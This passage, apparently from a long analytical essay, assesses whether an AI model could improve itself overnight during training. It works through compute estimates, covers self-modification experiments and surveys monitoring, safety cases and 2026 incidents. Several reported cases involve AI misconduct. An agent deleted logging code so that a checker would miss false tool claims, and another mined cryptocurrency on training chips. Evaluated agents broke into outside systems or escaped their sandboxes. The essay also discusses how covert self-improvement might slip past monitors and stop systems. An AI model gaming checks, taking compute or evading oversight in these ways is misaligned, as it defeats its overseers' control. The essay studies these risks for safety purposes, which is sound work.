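| Post-training change (1% of the larger run) | 5 × 10^24 | 35 hours | 29 days | 3 days |

Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4, the larger run, took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. That is 103 days on 100,000 chips or 5.6 years on 5,000. These times are similar to those in the table but shorter, because the estimates of total FLOP and chip-hours together imply about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip, which is more than the table assumes. Both estimates rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, so neither is precise.

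The table favors the scenario by assuming that spare chips work as well as chips in a planned run. In Meta's cluster, groups of 3,072 GPUs had full-speed connections, but the links between groups could carry only a seventh of the traffic the chips could produce. Five thousand spare chips scattered across such a cluster would spend more time waiting for data from one another. Which chips were spare would also change as other jobs started and stopped.

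Even with those generous assumptions, the spare compute is far too small for a takeoff in one night. In sixteen hours, the spare chips perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than one four-thousandth of a run the size of Grok 4's. To finish the post-training change in that time, the model would first need to make it about 43 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues list yearly improvements of three- to tenfold. At those rates, the whole field takes one to two years to achieve a tenfold gain, and the model would have to find that gain before the last column of the table applied.

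The model would have plenty of computing power for thinking. Suppose a network of 400 billion weights runs at a tenth of its chips' peak rate, since chips are less efficient when they generate text. At that rate, 500 of the 5,000 spare chips could produce about 3.6 billion tokens overnight, as much text as in more than 25,000 books. The compute bottleneck would be in testing, because any plan for a better network still needs a test and the spare chips can't run tests quickly.

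### Ways round the limit

People who expect a fast takeoff can accept this arithmetic and still dispute the conclusion, because the retraining objection doesn't apply to post-training or scaffold changes. A process that stays hidden for a month could already reach the bottom row of the table.

But one per cent may be too low for post-training that makes a large difference. Epoch assumed that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent as much computing as training the models they started from. At 30 per cent of the larger run, the change would take about two years and five months on the spare chips. Companies have since used more computing for this stage. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

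Small experiments would be a better use of the spare compute. Before training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta trained a series of small models, each using at most 10^22 FLOP. It used their results, together with those from its older Llama 2 models, to predict the large model's score on a test of science questions, and the prediction was only slightly too low. The spare chips in the example could finish a 10^22 FLOP experiment in 83 minutes, so they could run eleven in a night, or hundreds of smaller ones. A model with good judgement about what to test might learn a lot from them.

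However, Meta made its prediction for a design it had already chosen. Small experiments are less reliable at showing whether a new method that helps a small network will also help a large one. If their results are often misleading, the model has to repeat its tests at larger sizes. An experiment at a hundredth of Grok 4's size takes as much compute as the post-training change in the table, which is 29 days on the spare chips.

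The most promising way around the limit is for the model to test its ideas on the spare chips and then apply the good ones to its own training run. The other 95,000 chips would do most of the computation without the model having to take them from anyone. A change to the learning rate or the choice of data could work like this, and engineers might not see anything wrong with a run that was going unusually well.

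The limit is then the time left in the night. Halfway through a run the size of Grok 4's, sixteen hours on the full cluster would add only about 1 per cent to the computation so far. If the model found a tenfold gain in efficiency at the start of the night, the extra training would equal about 9 per cent of all the earlier training. With a hundredfold gain, it would equal 92 per cent. At Cunningham and colleagues' 4.5 index points per doubling of efficiency, even the hundredfold gain would raise the model's score by only about four points, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

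That estimate is based on ordinary progress and might not apply to a very different kind of method. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, which he thinks could run on one graphics card, would make the whole table irrelevant. Someone who expects large language models to start the takeoff could instead assume more spare chips. If reinforcement learning left 40 per cent of the cluster idle instead of 5, every time in the last two columns would be one-eighth as long: the post-training change would take under four days, and a new run the size of Grok 4's about a year. A model could get still more compute by taking chips from researchers' jobs, on which OpenAI spent about nine times as much as on final runs in 2024, but those chips aren't spare, and the researchers waiting for results would have a reason to investigate.

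## Experiments in which AI systems improved their own code or training

A model with spare chips for a night would still have to find improvements worth testing. Researchers have studied this part of the scenario on its own. They give an AI system computing time, tools and a goal, and let it revise a network's weights, a program used in training, or a scaffold. These experiments can show whether a model can change what determines its ability, whether the model that makes an improvement benefits from it, and whether each improvement makes the next come faster. Because the system has permission, the experiments can't show whether a model would look for idle chips or whether anyone would notice.

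Many of these projects are called self-improvement, but some of the systems change a different model, and most run on a model that has already finished training. People also choose the goal and the test. These details affect how relevant a result is to a takeoff during training.

### Rewriting the scaffold

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, begins with a short program called the seed improver. It takes a piece of code, asks a language model for better versions, and keeps the one with the highest score. The improver is code too, so it can also take itself as input. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) defines one round as

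I(t) = I(t−1) applied to [û, I(t−1), L]

Here I(t) is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The score û measures how much an improver raises results on ordinary programming tasks, since a program good at improving other programs may also be good at improving itself. With GPT-4 as the language model, the improver got better over several rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it got worse. L stays the same throughout, so any gains come from a better program for using the model's existing abilities.

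The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a whole coding agent. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent can be chosen by chance.
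2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. An agent that can still edit code joins the archive, and the system discards the rest.

The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents added better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs, and a review step. Zhang and colleagues kept the first agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see, but this also left many easy improvements to find.

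A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The system worked on two agents at a time, so the 80 rounds took as long as 40 run one after another, at about eight hours each. At that speed, it would complete two successive rounds in a sixteen-hour night.

The system also gamed a test in a separate trial, in which the researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. A checking program looked for markers in the agents' logs. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, so the checker found nothing wrong and the false claims continued. The researchers discovered this by reading the agent's code. If the system had kept building on that agent, they could not have used its score to judge whether the problem was getting better.

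In a control run, the original agent wrote every modification, so later agents couldn't use their new abilities to make further improvements. This run ended with lower scores than the main run, which suggests that agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents, as the scenario requires. But the main run's higher final score doesn't show that improvement sped up from round to round. The agents also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the weights of the underlying models stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues say that agents could in principle rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for future work because training a model takes so much computing.

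Later systems remove some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. This comes closer to measuring the agent's ability to improve than its own test score does. The same survey covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task, so it benefits from the changes within the same session.

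#### Why the gains shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, point out that a test with a maximum score forces gains to shrink. An agent that scores 50 per cent can gain at most 50 more points in total, however good it becomes at improving itself. Levelling off on such a test is therefore weak evidence that self-improvement has stopped.

In one experiment, a coding agent had four attempts at each of 55 real programming problems and could revise its earlier work. The gain from each extra attempt fell towards zero, although the problems that remained were also harder. In 401 sessions of commercial software development, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next. But it also fell in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so the decline may have little to do with AI.

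Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that an agent's self-revision levels off when the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. A new tool can enlarge that set. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, which lets it check repairs it couldn't check before. On their account, such tools can delay the ceiling on improvement, but an agent with frozen weights still has one. They assume this ceiling rather than prove it, and they haven't run the experiment they propose, which would add tools one at a time to a fixed model.

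Their account does fit a study they cite, in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This approach beat more structured methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in STOP also suggests that a scaffold loop needs a fairly capable model to help at all.

### Speeding up the code that trains models

AlphaEvolve has improved software that Google uses in production. It uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It had also made a *kernel*, a small program that performs one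 operation on a chip, 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

The 23 per cent speed-up saved only 1 per cent of the total time, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of it. The search would have to find many such gains in other parts of the code to make a large difference.

Engineers could install the faster kernel in a run already under way, but a 100-day run would finish only one day sooner. The better scheduling rule makes the scenario less likely, because it leaves fewer chips idle. Chen and colleagues count AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development. Finished Gemini models found the changes and later ones benefit from them, so the feedback here runs from one generation to the next.

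In a test closer to what a model would have to do to speed up its own training, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small language model and asks for a faster version. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

That is a seventeenfold increase in eleven months, but it compares successive Claude models on the same task, so it doesn't show one model becoming steadily faster at improving code. A 52-fold speed-up is also possible only if the original program wastes almost all of its running time. Llama 3's training, by contrast, would have been at most about 2.6 times as fast with its chips running at their full advertised peak. The result is good evidence that models can now do this kind of engineering, but not that they could make a well-tuned training run 52 times as fast.

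### Letting a model direct the training

Faster code produces the same model sooner, but a better model requires a change in what the network learns. SEAL, a system developed at MIT, lets a model write its own training material. The SEAL paper, *Self-Adapting Language Models*, calls each piece a *self-edit*. A self-edit may restate new information in a more useful form and may also specify training settings, such as the learning rate.

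SEAL has two loops (The Brighter Side of News, *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*). In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a self-edit and trains on it. The system then tests whether the updated model answers questions better. In the outer loop, the system collects the self-edits that helped and trains the model to write more like them.

The researchers tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and tested it on questions about passages it could no longer see. The model answered about 33 per cent correctly at first, and training on the passages themselves barely helped. After two rounds of the outer loop, training on its own notes raised the figure to 47 per cent.

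SEAL comes closest of these experiments to within-run improvement. The model is in post-training, its own output determines the next change to its weights, and it learns to produce better changes. In MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, co-lead author Jyothish Pari describes the goal as a model "that can keep improving itself". But SEAL improves only at making notes on short passages. The researchers fixed the two loops and chose the questions, and two rounds are too few to show acceleration. The model also began to forget earlier passages when it absorbed many in a row.

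#### An automated training team

*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports a larger-scale experiment, in which an AI system ran post-training for a Nemotron model of 30 billion weights with no human in the loop. The system proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It completed four rounds over several weeks. According to the paper, earlier public demonstrations of autonomous AI research used models about the size of GPT-2, with some 124 million weights.

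Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes the resulting gains as modest. It adds that the system used its results to change how it approached later experiments, so knowledge passed from one round to the next. But the four rounds took several weeks, which is far slower than four in a night. The same system also post-trained models with 120 and 550 billion weights. The paper claims only that the process ran to completion at those sizes, because there was no human result for comparison.

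Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that he doesn't think such work leads to AI systems that build ever better ones. He noted that programs have refined themselves through feedback for decades. In his view, real recursive self-improvement would also require a system to improve its training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. A takeoff in one night would have to use the chips already in place, so requiring better hardware seems too strict for that scenario. His point about testing is harder to dismiss, because a system that tests itself badly can't tell which of its changes to keep.

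A-Evolve-Training also had a clear target, which was to raise benchmark scores. Open-ended research rarely has one. Chen and colleagues find that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. They also cite Anthropic's view that current systems are well advanced at carrying out research but still limited in choosing which problems matter.

A model that is good at speeding up programs may therefore not be good at deciding what to study or when a result is convincing. A model improving itself during training would also need some of that judgement, unless it made only changes that a computer can score.

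### Editing weights without training

Unreadable weights are one of the main reasons to doubt that a network could rewrite itself. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a November 2026 study from MIT by Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues, tested this doubt by having OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of other networks without any training.

Their largest result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights. The model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit for an answer. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, says that 85 of the first 96 test answers reached that limit. Astra, which could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, traced the repetition to a pattern in two of the network's layers. It weakened that pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of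 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

The researchers then tried Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely gets stuck in loops. Its score went from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. They concluded that editing can remove an obstacle to an ability that a model already has, but may not be able to create a new one.

Kundu (2026) repeated the study in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, using Claude Opus 5.5 and stricter controls. Claude raised Qwen's score from 6.7 per cent to 51.4 per cent with 10 batches of practice problems, 55.2 per cent with 25 and 58.1 per cent with 50. Most of the gain was thus possible with 10 batches, and using five times as many added less than seven points. Claude also tried to improve Gemma but failed.

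Astra's repair changed the network's inner layers, whereas Claude's edits all acted on the output. They made the choice of each next word more random and changed how likely the model was to write "Wait" or to end its reasoning. The added randomness alone accounted for about a third of the improvement in mathematics, where the score rose at least sixfold. Engineers can add the same randomness without changing the weights, by raising an ordinary setting called the temperature.

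#### Adding an ability

Editing a model can sometimes give it a new ability as well as remove an obstacle. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a coding agent added new parts to a small language model so that it could do exact addition. All ten official sessions succeeded. The edited models were right every time on numbers of up to 30 digits, even though the agent could test them only on numbers of up to 12 digits. However, the agent had a manual of procedures and lessons from earlier sessions.

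But people have known for centuries how to add, and the agent could translate the method into weights. Kundu noticed a similar pattern in simple control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. Claude repaired some of these networks and wrote others from scratch, and every successful one implemented a known textbook method. Encoding a known method in weights is useful because the model can then apply it quickly and reliably, but a takeoff would require a model to encode abilities that it doesn't yet have and that nobody has described.

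Performance also varies by task. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing and writing weights. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall. The best systems could read small networks and write working control programs, but they couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Qwen's looping may have been an unusually easy fault to find and fix.

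#### A model that edits a copy of itself

In all these cases, a strong model edited a much weaker one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own 27 billion weights and to its graded answers on practice problems. It could run test versions of itself up to 20 times per session. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning.

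The model detected that many of its answers reached the length limit before they were finished, while nearly all the answers it finished were correct. In its best session, it raised one number in each of 48 layers by 0.5. This number helps control how the layer carries information through a text. After the edit, the model reached the limit less often, and its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The model answered each problem eight times, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

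Fan and colleagues say that the model's accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions, but every session began with the original weights, so each accepted edit replaced the last instead of building on it. In five sessions, the model withdrew its edit or found none worth keeping. The other three produced accuracies of 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 per cent, in that order. If the order had been reversed, accuracy would have risen to 63.8 per cent and then fallen twice. The experiment shows that a model can find a useful change to its own weights, but not that such improvements compound. Fan and colleagues leave further rounds to future work.

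Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion damaged themselves by adding random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. The largest model measured where its successful and failed answers differed, tested its ideas and dropped those that didn't work. A model early in training might resemble the smaller ones, and so be more likely to damage itself than to begin improving rapidly. Nobody has tried the experiment on checkpoints from a training run in progress.

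Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model until it solved nothing. The intact model found the damaged part and restored the copy's accuracy to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. When the researchers applied only the model's change to the damaged part, accuracy reached 55 per cent, so its unnecessary changes elsewhere had lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model had misjudged how far the damage extended, and such mistakes could accumulate over many rounds of self-improvement.

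### Fixed tests and small scale

The table compares the main experiments on the points that matter for a takeoff during training.

| Experiment | What changed | Still in training? | Who set the goal and test? | Did one round speed up the next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Its own scaffold | No | Researchers | Improvers got better with GPT-4, but speed is unknown |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | No | Researchers | Better agents made better changes, but speed is unknown |
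| AlphaEvolve | Code for training later Gemini models | No | Google's engineers | Slightly: training takes 1 per cent less time |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Code for training a separate small model | No | Anthropic | Not tested |
| SEAL | Its own weights, through training | Yes, in post-training | Researchers | Self-edits got better, but speed is unknown |
| A-Evolve-Training | Another model's weights, through training | The other model was | Researchers | Later rounds used earlier results, but speed is unknown |
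| MIT's weight editing | Another model's weights | No | Researchers | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B's self-editing | A copy of its own weights | No | Researchers | No: each session started afresh |

These experiments are strong evidence that a model can change what determines its ability. Models have improved their scaffolds, written faster training code and found useful edits to their own weights. The evidence that improvement accelerates is much weaker. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL both show an improved system making better improvements, but neither shows the time between equal gains getting shorter, which is needed to predict a takeoff from a growth model.

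Every system in these experiments worked towards a test that people had chosen. According to Chen and colleagues, self-improvement is strongest where the checks are most reliable, as with a formal proof, and weakest where a model judges itself. Nearly all the 1,250 papers in their survey study improvement against a fixed outside standard. They distinguish this from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. A fixed test keeps the system from drifting, but it limits what the system can discover and eventually hides further progress. They also describe "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one research project to the next but the system accumulates no knowledge of how to do research.

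The small scale of these experiments could make the scenario look either less or more likely than it is. Larger models may be better at improving themselves, as the Qwen family suggests, but they also take more compute to test. Slow testing limited even Qwen3.5-27B. In its first session, the model could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, which made each test slow. It ran only five comparisons and withdrew its edit. Fan and colleagues cut the limit to 4,096 tokens for the next session. The same model then had time for fifteen comparisons and found an edit that improved its accuracy on new problems by 1.1 points.

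## Whether training runs go on uninterrupted and unwatched

The scenario's fourth assumption is that nobody looks at the training run, or nobody stops it, until the gains have compounded. Since July 2026 there has been evidence about this from cases in which AI systems did things their developers hadn't authorised and companies had to decide whether to stop training.

### What engineers can see

The training code for every large run logs the average error, the size of each update and the speed of the chips. Software alerts an engineer if the error jumps or a machine fails. Engineers use these logs mainly to catch breakdowns. Software handled nearly all the interruptions to Llama 3's training, so a healthy run may go all night without anyone touching it, as the run in the scenario does.

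Engineers can measure a model's abilities during training by testing saved checkpoints. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that company policies typically call for tests during training and both before and after deployment. But a test measures only what the model could do when engineers saved the checkpoint. If they test once a week, a jump in ability the night after a test can go unmeasured for six days.

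A newer kind of supervision monitors the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate text.

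In August 2026, OpenAI required this for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, but only for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company now monitors all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations. The system doesn't cover ordinary pretraining, but that matters little as long as the model takes no actions. It may not cover smaller runs either. In Gwern's story, HQU similarly stayed below the size at which companies had to report a run.

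The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model with permission to edit its own training code could improve itself without doing any of these.

### What triggers a new safety assessment

The strictest rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies when a model under development reaches a "Critical" level of ability in a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, and confirmed it on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). An overnight takeoff would finish long before an assessment like this one, although OpenAI did tighten its monitoring of Astra without waiting for the result.

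Other rules depend on a schedule or on a model's release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, those it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if post-training changes what a model can do.

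Anthropic once used the amount of training as a trigger for assessing its models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model reached four times the *effective compute* of the last one assessed. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computation. The policy also called for an assessment after six months of accumulated post-training and similar improvements. Even the compute rule could have missed a takeoff in one night. In the earlier example of a Grok 4-sized run, sixteen hours of training with a hundredfold gain in efficiency added 92 per cent to the training already done, which is less than a doubling.

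Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the update also rolled back Anthropic's commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them.

OpenAI has proposed a trigger that could work faster. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level. The main measure would be *perplexity*, which is e^L, where L is the average prediction error. A network that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and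 one that always gives it a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100.

The training code already calculates L at every step of pretraining, so a sudden improvement would show up immediately. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Many of those gains come from reinforcement learning. The measure therefore works best in pretraining, where a takeoff is harder to explain.

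### A safety case before training continues

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

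Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should use checkpoints from frontier runs to look for gaps in their own sandboxes and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

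This last rule addresses the unattended night directly, since an unanswered alarm would stop the run. It still depends on something raising the alarm.

OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

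### Two early cases

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI described The AI Scientist, a system that uses finished language models to plan machine-learning experiments, write the code, run it and report the results. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It did this by editing the experiment script, which was part of its job. Sakana wrote in its announcement that the system had tried to modify "its own code", which makes it sound as if an AI had rewritten itself. The system's language models did not change, and they were not being trained, so there was no training run to stop.

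The second case did happen during training. *Let It Flow*, a paper by a team at Alibaba on its ROME agent, reports that during reinforcement learning the agent used some of its chips to mine cryptocurrency, which wasn't part of its tasks. The team was first alerted by firewall alarms about the training servers, which it treated as an ordinary security problem. The alarms recurred over several runs before the team matched their times to the agent's actions.

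This is the closest reported case to a model taking computing power for itself. But the chips already belonged to the training run, so the agent didn't find spare compute. The mining also slowed the training that might have improved the agent. The only account is the team's own reconstruction.

### July to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

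OpenAI already monitored frontier training runs and the internal use of its models, but not every run or evaluation that used tools. It later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The replay suggests that a week's delay was avoidable, but it was an easier test than a new incident would be because OpenAI already knew what had happened.

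The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described unexpected failures by a model the company had trained for long tasks. OpenAI said its existing tests had missed these failures, which appeared only when employees used the model. It paused their access, built new tests, and then restored limited access. The pause applied to the model's use rather than its training, but the missed failures weaken the case for relying on checkpoint tests alone.

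Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, so up to three months had passed.

OpenAI's next incident came during training. On 20 September, a research model reached a public chatbot on the internet, although the run's safety case assumed that it couldn't. Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026) gives the times:

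- 9:50: the chatbot's first reply reached the model.
- 10:02: the monitoring system sent its highest-priority alert.
- 10:05: a person acknowledged the alert.
- 12:34: staff stopped the run by hand.

Under OpenAI's August rule, the teams should have paused the run by about 10:32 unless they could show the alarm was false. The run continued for another two hours. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the run hadn't stopped automatically as the company expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

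The safety case had also correctly assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to reach the internet, but the decision to stop the run was the weak point.

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs faster. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model must check that the job still has permission before generating a response. Within 35 seconds of a person or monitor ordering a stop, the job can no longer make progress. If Control Room fails, the models stop too.

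The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which took up nearly all the delay in September. A model that ran a copy of itself on idle chips might use software that runs without Control Room's permission. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, so the company has at least considered that possibility.

### What the companies stopped

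Companies paused training several times in the second half of 2026, and not always because of an incident.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | To strengthen safeguards after the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | To put stricter safety and security requirements in place |
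| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | To improve alignment and security |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | The September incident |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher safety standard |

The August pauses were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest were on hold. September's pause was broader and, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, lasted 11 days. OpenAI restarted training with its models cut off from the internet.

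OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the model's behaviour, according to the India.com report *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*.

Cancelling a release is different from pausing training. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its authorised task. But the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that Astra wasn't one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused. The company hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

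### How far the incidents support the assumption

The pauses are good evidence against the idea that a company would let a suspicious run continue because stopping would set it back. OpenAI stopped other runs as well as the one that had gone wrong. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said this put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic's delay was also a setback. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

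But the pauses that followed incidents all came after someone had noticed a problem. OpenAI needed about a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic needed up to three months, and Alibaba's alarms recurred over several runs. A takeoff that went unnoticed for that long would have had all sixteen hours of Sable's night. In September, OpenAI's monitors took only twelve minutes to detect a problem, but two and a half hours passed between the acknowledgement and the stop, which is about 15 per cent of Sable's night.

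The known incidents may also be a biased sample, because unnoticed incidents go unreported. In the Alibaba case the first sign was a firewall alarm, and in July the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it. A model that stayed inside the cluster and only improved its own training would have set off no firewall alarm and left no outside victim to disclose it. Engineers might find it through the scheduler's records, a checkpoint test or a strange change in the training code, but these incidents don't show whether they would.

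Much also depends on which company runs the training. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The evidence that they are willing comes mainly from two companies that had recently had public failures.

### Whether any of the models was improving itself

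No model in these cases made itself more capable. Sakana's system made edits that would have given it more time for an experiment. Alibaba's agent used chips for mining. The September model was looking for the answer to a search task, and the reward system penalised what it did. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Understanding the scoring could have raised their scores without making them better at the work.

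The cases do make part of the scenario more believable. Models in training have taken actions that nobody asked for, and one diverted computing power. A model that can do this might also reach its training code, but the incidents provide no evidence that it would know how to improve that code.

New rules about self-improvement mostly concern the slower loop between generations. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. If each new model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most 26 generations a year, however quickly the models worked. The wait begins only once there is a new model to use, so it wouldn't slow a model still in training.

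## What laboratories measure and what forecasters expect

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set thresholds for how much AI may speed up AI research before stricter safeguards apply, and in November 2026 both reported reaching one. Their evidence comes from models helping to develop the next generation of models, which is a slower loop than self-improvement during training. It is the best available measurement of whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress, and many people treat it as a sign that runaway self-improvement is close.

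### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

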